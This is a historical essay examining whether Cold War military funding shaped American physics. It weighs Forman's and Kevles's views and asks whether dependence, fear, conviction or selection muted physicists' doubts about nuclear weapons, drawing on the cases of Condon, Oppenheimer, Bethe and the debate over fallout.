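One substitute is a field with a different patron. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, got its first important postwar money in America from private donors. Rickles (2021) summarizes his research on these donors, done partly with David Kaiser, in *Behind the scenes of the 1957 Chapel Hill Conference*. The financier Roger Babson, who blamed gravity for the drowning of two relatives, set up a foundation to look for antigravity, and it offered a $1,000 essay prize. Bryce DeWitt, a young physicist who could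 study gravity only as a hobby, wrote an entry in one evening, dismissing the search for antigravity as a waste of time and complaining that nobody funded serious work on gravity.

The foundation passed the essay around, and DeWitt heard from Agnew Bahnson, who owned an air-conditioning company and hoped to build a flying machine powered by gravity control. Bahnson's support led to the Institute of Field Physics at the University of North Carolina, founded in September 1955. In 1957 the institute held a conference at Chapel Hill that did much to start the search for gravitational waves. Rickles thinks research on gravity would have fallen decades behind without this odd combination of people and circumstances.

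This appears to support Forman's argument strongly. One of the most fundamental theories in physics had to rely on funding from a man who wanted a flying saucer, even though the field had more money than ever before.

But the neglect of gravity research began before the military money arrived, so defense agencies did not cause it, though they may have prolonged it. *Closing in on the Cosmos* (2019), a history of cosmology, reports the historian Jean Eisenstaedt's finding that research on gravity stagnated from the mid-1920s to the 1950s. In *The Renaissance of Einstein's Theory of Gravitation*, Blum, Giulini and colleagues write that most theorists left relativity in the 1920s because quantum mechanics was more exciting, had closer ties to experiment and promised better careers.

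Research in general relativity did not stay privately funded for long. From 1956 to 1963 the relativist Joshua Goldberg ran an Air Force program that supported it, and one of the program's earliest grants helped pay for the Chapel Hill conference, according to *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity*. *Robert Dicke and the naissance of experimental gravity physics, 1957-1967* reports that junior physicists at Princeton typically spent half their time on research paid for by a funding agency, often a military one. Aircraft companies also paid for some gravity research, and the graduate students joked that the companies were hoping for antigravity.

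Relativity may not have had a revival for patronage to explain. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) reports that scattered groups of relativists suddenly joined into one large collaboration network between 1959 and 1960. But Hubert Goenner, in *A Golden Age of General Relativity?* (2016), argues that the American "golden age" may have been just the general growth of physics after Sputnik. If he is right, relativity's growth depended more on the amount of funding than on who provided it.

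The episode does confirm that private patrons have agendas. Bahnson kept pursuing antigravity while paying for an institute whose publicity carried a notice disowning the subject. He wanted a device, but DeWitt used his money to do physics, much as other physicists did with the Navy's. Rickles thinks the military agencies that later supported gravity research also hoped for something practical.

Industry was another possible patron. After the war, the University of Chicago set up Institutes for Basic Research with people and equipment that the Manhattan Project had brought to campus. In *The Simple and Courageous Course*, Martin describes how the university's left-leaning scientists and administrators allied themselves with conservative industrial interests. It would be useful to compare the institutes' research with that of Navy-funded departments, although Chicago's physicists had also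 worked on the bomb project.

### Physics in other countries

Few foreign countries had both strong physics and no military demand to compare with the United States. The Soviet Union is of little use as a comparison because, by the estimate in The Point, about 87 percent of its research budget late in the Cold War went to institutes serving industry and especially the military.

West Germany is a more useful comparison because it had no armed forces until 1955. Werner Heisenberg's physics institute reopened in Göttingen in 1946 and took up nuclear physics, quantum field theory and elementary particles. *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) reports that relativity depended on individual university professors until the early 1950s. So physicists without a military patron chose much the same fields as the Americans and also neglected relativity. This counts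 against the idea that defense money explains why Americans preferred nuclear physics. However, this is only one institute, and Heisenberg had spent the war working on nuclear fission for the German government.

*New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War* (Heyck and Kaiser 2010) introduces studies that trace, among other things, how science in other countries became more American during the Cold War. If American military money changed American physics, and foreign physicists then copied the changes, a similar pattern abroad would not rule out that money as a cause.

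### The Mansfield Amendment

The most promising comparison is between American physics before and after 1969. That year Senator Mike Mansfield, reacting to the Vietnam War, got Congress to bar the Defense Department from paying for any research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function."

The amendment's wording supports Kevles, because Congress would have had little reason to pass such a law if the Pentagon had been paying only for research it could use. Some generals were happy to comply, since the Pentagon already doubted that campus research was worth its cost. According to The Point, the amendment shifted military-sponsored science toward applied work without reducing the total amount.

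Defense Department funding of university research, however, fell by nearly two thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered, according to *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026). Universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had Defense Department money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. The American lead narrowed in fields the department had driven.

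This last finding gives Forman some support, since it suggests that the military had made those fields larger or stronger than they would otherwise have been. The rest fit Kevles's view better, because academic science mostly shrank when it lost military patronage, rather than becoming free to do something better. The ideal experiment would have moved the same sum from the Pentagon to a civilian agency. Congress did give the National Science Foundation more money, but not enough to prevent a decline, and the draft and campus protests were changing universities at the same time. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of a new patron from those of a smaller budget.

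Oceanography gives Forman's side a better before-and-after case. ONR was the only patron of American oceanographic research for several decades, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Naomi Oreskes's book. When oceanographers later had to look for new funding, they turned toward environmental issues. Public interest in the environment was also rising, so money was not the only cause. But the shift is what one would expect if the Navy had been setting the agenda, and it is hard to explain if oceanographers had simply been studying whatever interested them.

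### What is left when the blame is taken out

Some of the hostility in this debate has little to do with evidence. Wolfe recalls a meeting of historians of science at which colleagues objected to the phrase "Cold War social science." Wolfe eventually realized that some of them had teachers or colleagues who had done such work, and heard the phrase as an accusation. Wolfe thinks Forman's side is right that military funding had pervasive and harmful effects. But the funding cannot explain why officials believed that pure science would help win the Cold War, or why much of the public agreed. Wolfe also suspects that historians who condemn the scientists with military ties are partly trying to excuse everyone else.

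Apart from the question of blame, Forman and Kevles agree on a surprising amount. Kevles says that physics became part of the national security system across a broad front, and Forman would agree. The part of Forman's position that survives is his claim that military money decided which fields would grow fastest. The evidence for this is good in quantum electronics and oceanography but poor in particle physics, where physicists got machines that the armed services could hardly use. "Distortion" is the wrong word for this influence, and the claim that the military merely used physicists does not fit Stanford.

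Kevles is right that there was no existing program of pure physics that lacked only funding, and that physicists mostly got what they asked for. His weakest evidence is that they were pleased, since they would also have been pleased if Forman's account were correct.

Neither historian shows that a patron can buy conclusions, and Heyck and Kaiser give an example from social science in which the patron did not. The military chose the question and paid the Russian Research Center to interview refugees from the Soviet Union, but the researchers concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

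## The case that dependence muted physicists' doubts about weapons

Forman and Kevles argued mostly about which problems physicists chose. Whether military money also affected what physicists thought of weapons is a separate question, and some people at the time bluntly said it did. The Saturday Evening Post's *50 Years Ago* (2018) reprints a 1968 article claiming that military domination had largely "corrupted or silenced" the scientific community. That accusation covers both what physicists believed and what they said.

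The 1968 article overstates things, since plenty of scientists were arguing loudly about weapons that year. A better version of the argument needs no bribes or threats:

1. Physicists' laboratories, students and professional standing depended on defense agencies.
2. Asking whether those agencies' weapons were too dangerous could cost a physicist some of this, and not asking cost nothing.
3. Over the years, people tend to stop doing things that cost them, often without deciding to.
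4. Few people outside physics understood the weapons well enough to ask the same questions.

On this argument, physicists could stop asking about the dangers even though nobody had told them to.

### Morrison's warning

Philip Morrison had worked on the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and walked through Hiroshima a month after its destruction. In October 1946 he spoke about military research contracts at a public forum run by the *New York Herald Tribune*. A history excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, quotes the speech. Morrison said that the armed services had supported half the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society, and that some schools got 90 percent of their research money from the Navy.

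The contracts were friendly and covered all kinds of work. Morrison feared that the services would later get too few new weapons for their money, that their own budgets would shrink, and that the fine print would begin to include references to results and "specific weapon problems." By then, he feared, war would have bought science "on the installment plan."

Morrison also explained why physicists signed contracts. They needed machines that no university could afford, and a physicist offered a nice contract "would be more than human to refuse." But he said the physicist "knows the situation is a wrong and dangerous one." In this account, money changes what physicists do but not their judgment. Morrison was mainly discussing the independence of research, and only indirectly whether physicists would speak up about bombs.

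Morrison correctly predicted that the contract terms would tighten, but he expected it more than twenty years too soon. The contracts stayed loose through the 1950s, and Congress did not require a direct military purpose until the Mansfield Amendment of 1969. According to the history that quotes him, his fears came true faster than anyone expected, but it describes the spread of secrecy in universities, which is a different problem.

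Morrison's career does not fit easily with the claim that dependence silenced people. He joined Cornell in 1946, and *Time* reported around then that the university had $200,000 in Navy research contracts. *Philip Morrison* (Eisenberg 1982) reports that he still became one of the most politically active scientists of the 1950s. In response, anticommunists tried to get him fired, and Cornell delayed his promotion for so long that the physics department talked of proposing no one else until the university acted. But the pressure Eisenberg describes came from a newsletter, a Senate subcommittee and the university's trustees, not from the Navy.

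### Five routes from dependence to silence

Dependence could have made physicists quieter or less worried in at least five ways, and each should have left different evidence behind.

1. Fear of losing money. Physicists have doubts but keep them private. Their letters should be gloomier than their speeches, and they should talk more freely after they retire or find another funder.
2. The wish to keep access. Officials stop inviting an adviser who embarrasses them. Advisers should therefore argue hard in closed meetings and say little outside, even when they have no grant at stake.
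3. Secrecy. People who know the facts may not discuss them, and people who are free to talk cannot check what officials tell them. Silence should depend on who has a security clearance more than on who has a grant, and outsiders' opinions should shift when documents come out.
4. Narrowing to technical questions. Officials listen to physicists on whether a weapon will work, but not on whether anyone should build it. Physicists should keep criticizing weapons, but mostly for being expensive or ineffective.
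5. Motivated reasoning. Physicists weigh the evidence in the patron's favor without noticing. Their private and public statements should agree, and their mistakes should mostly make the patron's projects look safer.

Fear and the wish for access change only what physicists say, at least at first, while motivated reasoning changes what they believe. Secrecy affects both, because it keeps insiders from speaking and leaves outsiders with worse estimates. Narrowing starts as a rule about what to say, but a physicist who spends twenty years discussing only whether a missile defense would work may stop thinking about other questions.

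There is decent evidence that some scientific advisers wanted to keep their access. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger 2011) describes a generation of Manhattan Project veterans who worked through official channels and trusted in persuasion. One of them, Eisenhower's former science adviser George Kistiakowsky, opposed the Vietnam War but helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration because he hoped it would shrink the war. When military leaders used the research to expand the war instead, Kistiakowsky and a few others resigned quietly. They discussed politics in detail in letters to fellow scientists but stayed out of public protest. This is what one would expect from people protecting their access, but they had just given up much of it, so habit or loyalty probably mattered too.

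Morrison later drew a similar line between "insiders" such as Oppenheimer, who worked in secret with generals and diplomats, and "dissenters" like himself, who addressed the public from shabby rented offices. He remembered the dissenters as younger and less famous, and they also had less access to lose.

Advisers had reason to worry that public dissent would end their access to government. When a handful of President Nixon's science advisers publicly opposed an anti-ballistic missile system and a supersonic airliner that he wanted, Nixon abolished the whole advisory system. Bridger reports that later advisers came more often from military and industrial work, and that administrations frequently expected them to approve decisions already made. Even so, the opposition from Nixon's advisers shows that some people with a great deal to lose still dissented.

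A recollection in Caltech's magazine, Engineering and Science, says that before the war the phrase "classified research" would have meant nothing to most physicists. After the war, Time's *Science* column reported that no physicist who knew secrets could be sure which subjects were safe to discuss, and that talking to the wrong person might conceivably carry the death penalty. A physicist in that position would be careful no matter who paid for the laboratory. According to the history excerpted by the Los Alamos Study Group, secrecy also let people with uneasy consciences stay in their jobs on secret projects without facing criticism from outside, since hardly anyone knew what they were doing.

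The best firsthand evidence that weapons work could weaken physicists' doubts rather than hide them comes from Victor Weisskopf, a refugee physicist at Los Alamos. In a 1991 memoir that Bridger quotes, Weisskopf recalled that he and others had secretly wished the bomb would prove impossible, but that their misgivings "began to fade" as they became absorbed in the daily work. Germany's surrender removed the original reason for the project, yet he did not think of quitting. Bridger names only one scientist who objected to carrying on, Joseph Rotblat.

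However, Weisskopf's memoir does not fit the claim about patronage very well. It describes a wartime project that predated the postwar contract system, and it describes an absorbing task rather than a valued grant. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, similarly said that scientists returned to government research after the war because the work was "just too exciting." Weisskopf also did not come to think the bomb was less destructive. He stopped asking whether to build it, which is a change in attention more than in risk judgment. A memoir cannot isolate the effect of money, but psychologists have since tried to do so with experiments on conflicts of interest.

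### Rubinson on how the government contained dissent

The historian Paul Rubinson makes the fullest argument that the government blunted scientists' objections to nuclear weapons. In his dissertation, *Containing science*, he calls this "scientific containment", after the American policy of limiting Soviet power. He argues that scientists challenged nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War and that the government adapted its response to each challenge. It questioned the loyalty of some scientists who objected on moral grounds. When scientists objected on technical grounds, it promoted other scientists who had equally technical arguments for the weapons. Sometimes it adopted its critics' arguments for its own purposes.

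*Redefining Science* (Rubinson, 2016) explains why these tactics worked so well together. The government defined science as technical work that strengthened national security and dismissed moral objections as "emotional." Under that definition, a physicist who called a weapon immoral was no longer speaking as a scientist. Physicists could still object as scientists that a weapon would not work, but if a colleague said that it would, officials could choose between them. Physicists' pride in being objective and apolitical made these limits harder to escape.

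Rubinson starts with the Oppenheimer hearing of 1954. The AEC was retaliating partly for Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb and to Air Force plans. Rubinson thinks other scientists took the verdict as an ultimatum about what advice they could give. They did not break with the government, though some observers expected them to. By the late 1950s a new group of advisers had emerged who would hold back their moral views in return for influence.

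The case is messier than this suggests, even in Rubinson's own account. Several of Oppenheimer's enemies had personal grudges against him. He also wanted many more atomic bombs in place of the hydrogen bomb, so he did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

Rubinson's next cases are the chemist Linus Pauling, who tried to turn the public against nuclear weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller, who defended them. Their dispute ran up to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Hamblin (2013), another historian, thinks that scientific arguments about health and the environment had a tiny effect on the governments involved, which carried out a burst of tests in 1962. Those governments did respond to the political trouble caused by fallout, but the treaty they wrote set the scientific arguments aside without answering them. Hamblin's account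 fits Rubinson's thesis because the critics got a treaty without winning the scientific argument.

Rubinson's conclusion that the government's methods led to the "consistent defeat" of scientists' dissent seems too strong. Bridger treats the treaty banning atmospheric tests as the high point of the scientific advisers' efforts, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) credits some scientists with influencing weapons policy. The ban was a large part of what the critics wanted, even if governments agreed to it for other reasons.

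The nuclear winter controversy of the 1980s raises the same difficulty. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan publicized the hypothesis that smoke from fires in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the earth, perhaps disastrously. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing an article by Rubinson on the controversy, describes a reaction much like the one Rubinson found in earlier decades. Teller attacked the hypothesis, and many scientists thought Sagan's open dislike of the arms race was incompatible with objectivity. The historian Lawrence Badash found that the Reagan administration used nuclear winter as an argument for deterrence and missile defense.

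Yet *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (Rubinson, 2014) itself concludes that the nuclear winter hypothesis influenced the American debate and showed the "potency" of scientific arguments against nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with consistent defeat. Knoblauch thinks Rubinson still gives Sagan's publicity campaign too little credit. Sagan worked with a public relations firm, prepared a campus tour, and warned tens of millions of people in a single television appearance.

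Rubinson's best-supported claim is that scientists narrowed their arguments to technical questions. When mass protest against nuclear weapons revived in the 1980s, grassroots activists said that the weapons were immoral, an argument most scientists had given up. The argument had always been available, and the people who made it did not need officials to take them seriously as experts. Benjamin Wilson goes further in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), saying that the interests of weapons contractors and other institutions also shaped arms controllers' theories. A historian in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), however, accuses Wilson of sometimes misusing evidence.

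Rubinson's cases give much less support to the idea that dependence on money kept physicists quiet. Oppenheimer, Pauling and Sagan all voiced their doubts, and the government would not have needed tactics against dissent if patronage had already prevented it. Those tactics also had little to do with grants, since a physicist with a private fortune could still have lost a clearance or faced a rival expert at a hearing. Patronage might matter more for the scientists who never became famous dissenters. Rubinson says a majority accepted nuclear deterrence, explicitly or tacitly, but studies of prominent critics cannot explain why.

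### What would count against the claim

Because dependence could have muted doubts by any of five routes, almost anything a physicist did can be made to fit the claim. Silence can be read as fear, complaints only about cost as a narrowing of the question, and a belief that the weapon is safe as rationalization. The claim is worth testing only if its defenders say in advance which route they mean.

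Fear of losing money would look like a poor explanation if physicists' private letters contained no more doubt than their public statements, or if physicists said nothing new after their defense funding ended. Both results would still fit motivated reasoning, which predicts that physicists sincerely agreed with their funders. Testing for it requires comparing physicists who had the same information but different funders. If they judged the same danger alike, the money probably did not affect their judgment. If physicists held their opinions before their first defense contract, the contract did not create them.

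The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949 and 1950 counts against the crudest version of the claim. Drawing on a history by Robert Gilpin, the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* describes a split among the government's scientific advisers. The AEC's General Advisory Committee thought that not building the bomb would show that America sincerely wanted to end the arms race, while Teller and Ernest Lawrence disagreed. Teller said decades later, "I am afraid of ignorance." Bethe, who had opposed the bomb, said he would have been happy to remain ignorant. Scientists on both sides worked closely with the AEC, so dependence on it cannot explain why they disagreed.

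Dependence could still have made all of these physicists somewhat more tolerant of nuclear weapons. Testing this would require comparing them with American nuclear physicists who knew as much but took no defense money, and by 1950 there were very few. The committee's advice was also secret, so its frankness is not evidence of what physicists would risk saying in public.

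## Fear, conviction and selection as rival explanations

Physicists' reasons for keeping quiet about weapons could have little to do with who paid for their laboratories. Some physicists feared that investigators would call them disloyal. Others thought the Soviet Union was dangerous enough to justify the weapons. If physicists with doubts left weapons work, those who stayed would have looked more convinced than the profession as a whole, even if nobody had changed their mind.

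### Fear

Jessica Wang (not the Wang who studied the Stanford accelerator) describes what politically active physicists could lose in *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (2001). Secret work required a security clearance, and from 1947 the government also required a loyalty clearance for every federal employee, including those with no access to secrets. Congressional and state committees could summon scientists to question them about their politics. Many universities adopted loyalty standards and fired people who would not cooperate with investigators. The University of California required its faculty to swear that they were not Communists, and in 1950 it dismissed 31 who refused. By then physicists might also lose grants for nonsecret research or permission to travel abroad because of their political views.

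Edward Condon, a well-known theoretical physicist who directed the National Bureau of Standards, had almost all of these troubles. He had helped draft the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, and he favored scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. On March 1, 1948, J. Parnell Thomas, chairman of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, issued a report calling Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security."

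The committee complained about Condon's associations with foreigners and left-wingers but did not accuse him of any particular act. Condon remarked privately that he could deny having a wart on his nose, but if someone called him one of the ugliest men in town, he could only argue that he was quite pretty. The committee quoted an FBI letter about his contact with an alleged spy but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI said there was no evidence that the contacts had anything to do with espionage. It also made much of his pending AEC clearance, though the delay was due to a backlog at the AEC.

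Physicists defended Condon publicly. The American Physical Society backed him within four days of the attack on his loyalty, and physics departments wrote to President Truman. About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel Prize winners, endorsed a dinner in his honor. The AEC cleared him, and Truman defended him on stage. Many of these physicists already depended on Navy and AEC contracts, so it is hard to believe that the contracts had frightened them into general silence, although defending a colleague's loyalty is safer than attacking a weapon.

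Condon won in 1948, but the committee revived its charges in 1951, and he left the government for a job at Corning Glass Works. In 1952 the committee questioned him for six hours and found nothing. In June 1954 he got a clearance for a Navy project at Corning. The secretary of the Navy revoked it in October, and Vice President Nixon took credit for it while campaigning. Four boards had cleared Condon by then, but he gave up in December because he could see no end to the reviews.

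A clearance hearing resembled a trial, but the government only had to decide whether the scientist was a security risk, not prove that he or she had committed a crime. The FBI collected information, often from informants it would not name. The AEC then drew up a list of charges, which the scientist could answer before a board with a lawyer and witnesses. The board made a recommendation, and the AEC decided.

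The questioning could also go well beyond the charges. *A State of Rumor* (Jessica Wang, 2016) mentions the 1948 hearing of the scientist Robert Vought, much of which concerned a seminar series that was not among the AEC's charges. The AEC wrote in 1949 that employing Vought would not have endangered security, but he had already taken a job elsewhere. A few years later, someone in his position would not have got a hearing.

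Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 followed the same steps. The AEC let him choose between resigning quietly and defending himself, and he chose the hearing. Bethe recalled in an interview with Weiner (1972), *Hans Bethe*, that Oppenheimer had told him beforehand that the AEC could not risk finding Oppenheimer innocent. When Bethe testified, the government's lawyer tried to embarrass him by pointing out that the spy Klaus Fuchs had worked in his division at Los Alamos.

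In 1949 Oppenheimer told Thomas's old committee, in a closed session, that his former student Bernard Peters had been a Communist in Germany. The remarks leaked to a newspaper, and Peters feared for his job, although his university stood by him and soon promoted him. Condon wrote Oppenheimer a furious letter suggesting that he was informing on others to protect himself, and Oppenheimer partly took back what he had said. Five years later the review board cited this retraction as evidence that other people could coerce him. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Oppenheimer–Condon–Peters* (2025), Oppenheimer replied that the real pressure had come from kinder letters, including Bethe's.

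In *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Bethe argued that giving unpopular advice could be a special form of loyalty. The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) nevertheless voted 4 to 1 to deny Oppenheimer access to secret data. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who had called scientific manpower a war commodity, dissented.

Other advisers could learn from the Oppenheimer case that secret advice, old friendships and private letters might all count against them years later. An adviser who took this to heart would be careful in closed meetings as well as with reporters, while one who only wanted to keep access could still speak frankly in those meetings.

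Yet some advisers spoke out openly. Bethe was president of the American Physical Society in 1954, when Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. The society's members gave Oppenheimer a standing ovation, and Bethe drafted a public statement on the decision for its officers. He joined the White House science committee in 1956, pressed for a ban on nuclear tests, and made the case for one in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1960. He told Weiner that this did not harm his relations with Los Alamos or the science committee.

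But Bethe was famous and very hard to replace. Oppenheimer's brother and several of his former students, including David Bohm, lost their jobs in physics and struggled to find new ones. Condon thought watching this happen had made Oppenheimer "kind of a frightened man." Fear probably mostly affected people with less standing than Bethe, but a young physicist who decided not to sign something left no record of the decision.

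Fear may also have weakened the organizations that would have spoken for such people. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had founded to campaign for international control of atomic energy, came under heavy FBI surveillance after Fuchs confessed in 1950. In *Not just Oppenheimer*, von Hippel (2024) recounts that the federation declined until 1970, but he also says that the scientists' influence had faded well before the surveillance, when the public lost interest and the scientists went back to teaching. Wang, in *American Science in an Age of Anxiety*, likewise describes scientists who at first resisted the government and only later accommodated it.

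### Conviction

Bethe's case is the best evidence for conviction, because he changed sides on the hydrogen bomb while his university's patron stayed the same. The Navy funded Cornell's nuclear physics laboratory before, during and after the change.

In October 1949 Edward Teller asked Bethe to return to Los Alamos full time to work on the hydrogen bomb, and Bethe decided against it. Lewis Strauss, then an AEC commissioner, offered to make up any difference in salary. Bethe tried to explain that salary was not the problem, but Strauss was not interested in his reasons.

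After Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb program to go ahead in January 1950, government staff could no longer discuss it in public. Bethe was not a government employee, so he wrote an article against the bomb for *Scientific American*. The AEC had the printing plates destroyed and some technical statements removed, but the argument survived. Garwin and von Hippel (2005) recall in *In Memoriam* that Bethe thought a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties and values it was supposed to defend.

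North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Bethe was due to spend part of that summer at Los Alamos, working only on fission bombs. He saw the invasion as direct aggression and worried that the Soviets might attack in Europe as well, so he became willing to do more for the laboratory. At about the same time, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the existing design for a hydrogen bomb would not work. Bethe then started working on the hydrogen bomb, hoping to prove that nobody could build one. He testified in 1954 that this was his main motive, since a proof would have protected the United States better than the bomb itself.

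In the spring of 1951 Ulam and Teller came up with a new design for a hydrogen bomb. Bethe saw almost immediately that it would work. He told Sherwin, in *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, that the Soviets could then presumably build one too. He thought that if the bomb was possible, the United States should have it first. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) reports that he spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953.

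The Korean War made Bethe more willing to do weapons work in general, but he was not convinced about the hydrogen bomb until he saw the new design nearly a year later.

Bethe's judgment of the bomb's danger hardly changed. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay written in 1954 but kept secret until about 1980, Bethe (1982) still called the bomb a calamity and a perpetual danger to mankind. But his estimate of the danger of not building it had changed. "Once one is engaged in a race," he wrote, "one clearly must endeavor to win it." Even while working on the design, he was glad whenever something suggested that it might fail. He also asked the AEC's chairman, in a private letter, to postpone the first test. But he made no further public statements about the issue in those years, so the public heard much less doubt from him than he felt.

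One can be suspicious of these reasons. Bethe later said that somebody else would have done the work anyway, and that he might be a force for disarmament if he stayed at Los Alamos. Almost anyone in a weapons laboratory could say the same. Bethe himself seems to have been uneasy, since he added that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist." He also remembered the spirit at Los Alamos in 1952 as wonderful. An absorbing project can make doubts easier to put aside, as it had for Victor Weisskopf during the war.

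Money is a less plausible motive. Bethe told Weiner that he took consulting jobs in the 1950s partly for the income, because university salaries were poor and he had a mother to support. One of his clients designed missile warheads to survive reentry into the atmosphere. Because he spoke freely about consulting for money, he was probably not hiding a financial motive for working on the hydrogen bomb.

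Bethe thought many other physicists had come back to weapons work out of conviction. In his 1954 essay he wrote that most scientists had left Los Alamos in 1946, seeing no obvious need for a large peacetime weapons program. Then the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, which as much as anything made many of them willing to return at least part time. Bethe himself became a consultant again in 1947.

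### Selection

Selection makes a laboratory's staff look a little more united each time a critic leaves, even if nobody changes their opinion. Joseph Rotblat is a clear example. He left Los Alamos in 1944, after the Germans turned out to have no serious bomb project and he had heard General Groves say that the American one was now meant to subdue the Soviet Union. He took up medical uses of radiation and later ran the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

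Very few people left for Rotblat's reason, though. The theoretical division at Los Alamos shrank from over thirty scientists to eight in 1946, but according to Bethe, most of those who left wanted to teach, finish their training or do research they could discuss openly. Preferring open research is different from objecting morally to bombs, but these departures could still have left a less worried staff if the people who disliked secrecy were also the ones who worried most about weapons. That seems likely, but nobody measured it.

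When Bethe visited Los Alamos around April 1950 and defended the government advisers who had urged caution about the hydrogen bomb, he met "almost universal hostility." The theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 that year. Anyone who joined after January knew that the president had ordered a hydrogen bomb, so a physicist who opposed it had good reason to go elsewhere.

But Bethe was still arguing against the bomb when he returned in January 1951, and this time he found some of the staff quite sympathetic. Between the two visits, calculations by Ulam and others had shown that the old design had serious problems. Selection can't easily explain the change in the staff's response, because the laboratory was adding people rather than replacing them. The doubters may have been there all along and found it easier to speak once the project was going badly, or the new calculations may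 have changed some minds. Either way, people on the AEC's payroll became more openly skeptical of its most important project within nine months.

Selection also explains the weapons laboratories much better than it explains physics as a whole. Most people who left Los Alamos went to universities. Cornell staffed its nuclear laboratory almost entirely with Los Alamos veterans, including Philip Morrison and Robert Wilson, who were both active in the Federation of American Scientists. If the main effect of selection had been to move doubters out of weapons work, university physicists should have become very outspoken. To the extent that they stayed quiet, there must have been another cause.

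Investigations also influenced which physicists worked for the government. After the attack on Condon in 1948, the National Academy of Sciences warned in a statement, reproduced by World History Commons, that a pattern of such attacks would make it harder to persuade able scientists to take government jobs in peacetime. A physicist who avoided government work for this reason would be an example of both fear and selection.

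### Telling the causes apart

The explanations differ most in what should make physicists speak up, and how soon.

| Explanation | What should bring more open doubt | How quickly | Who should be quietest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Losing defense funds or finding another patron | Over years, as contracts end | Departments with big machines to run |
| Fear | Fewer investigations | Within a year or two | People with left-wing pasts or little standing, whoever pays them |
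| Conviction | A less threatening enemy, or new facts about a weapon | Within weeks or months | People who think the enemy most dangerous |
| Selection | Turnover of staff | As fast as people come and go | Weapons laboratories rather than universities |

The mid-1950s offer a partial test of whether fear or money kept scientists quiet. Senator Joseph McCarthy lost most of his influence at the end of 1954, while federal money for physics kept growing. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling and his allies collected the signatures of 11,000 scientists against nuclear testing in the atmosphere. If money had been the main reason for their silence, scientists should not have spoken out while funding was growing, whereas fear fits the timing quite well. But hydrogen bomb tests had also given scientists something new to worry about, and many of the signers were not physicists. Speaking out was also still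 risky. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists were behind his efforts.

The revival of the Federation of American Scientists in 1970 fits the funding explanation better, because the Pentagon was then cutting its support for campus research. However, the revival is equally consistent with the Vietnam War as the cause.

The years around 1950 are nearly useless for telling these explanations apart. Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying in January 1950, and the Korean War, with its surge in defense spending, began in June. A historian who found physicists quieter in 1951 than in 1948 could attribute this to the hunt for spies, the war or the defense spending. The return to weapons work after 1946 is hard to explain for the same reason, because the Soviets rejected international control of atomic energy in the same months that the Navy and the AEC began awarding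 contracts.

Even with better dates, the effects of money and fear would be hard to separate, because the same agencies were a source of both. The AEC could pay for a physicist's accelerator and withdraw his or her clearance. Civilian agencies had similar powers. According to Jessica Wang, scientists learned in 1969 that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had regularly kept people off its advisory panels for joining civil rights or antiwar protests.

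Condon faced this combination when he left Corning. In January 1955 New York University invited him to head its physics department, then withdrew the offer amid rumors that it would lose federal funds if it hired him. He spent that spring as a visitor at the University of Pennsylvania, where a trustee who was also a senior Navy official kept him from getting a permanent post. He got one at Washington University in St. Louis in 1956. If the rumors were true, Condon's politics made him a risk to New York University, but the university could be threatened only because it had federal money to lose.

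## What scientists disputed about radioactive fallout

Radioactive fallout from nuclear tests is probably the best case for comparing how scientists with different funders judged risk, because many of them assessed it at the same time from roughly the same facts. From 1954 to 1963, they argued publicly about the biology and about whether a tiny risk to each person matters when a whole population is exposed.

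### Bravo and the dust

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Bravo. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The bibliography in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Contamination from Weapon Tests* (1958) lists studies of the islanders and the boat's crew. The islanders had to leave because radiation on their atolls had reached harmful levels. One crew member, Mr. Kuboyama, died within seven months, and chemists found strontium-90 in his bones, liver and kidneys.

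Scientists agreed that fallout could injure people near a large explosion, but they disagreed about its effects on everyone else. A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into lighter ones, many of them radioactive, and throws them into the air as dust. Dust that stays in the lower atmosphere comes down within months. A hydrogen bomb also pushes fine dust into the stratosphere, and this dust settles over much of the earth for years.

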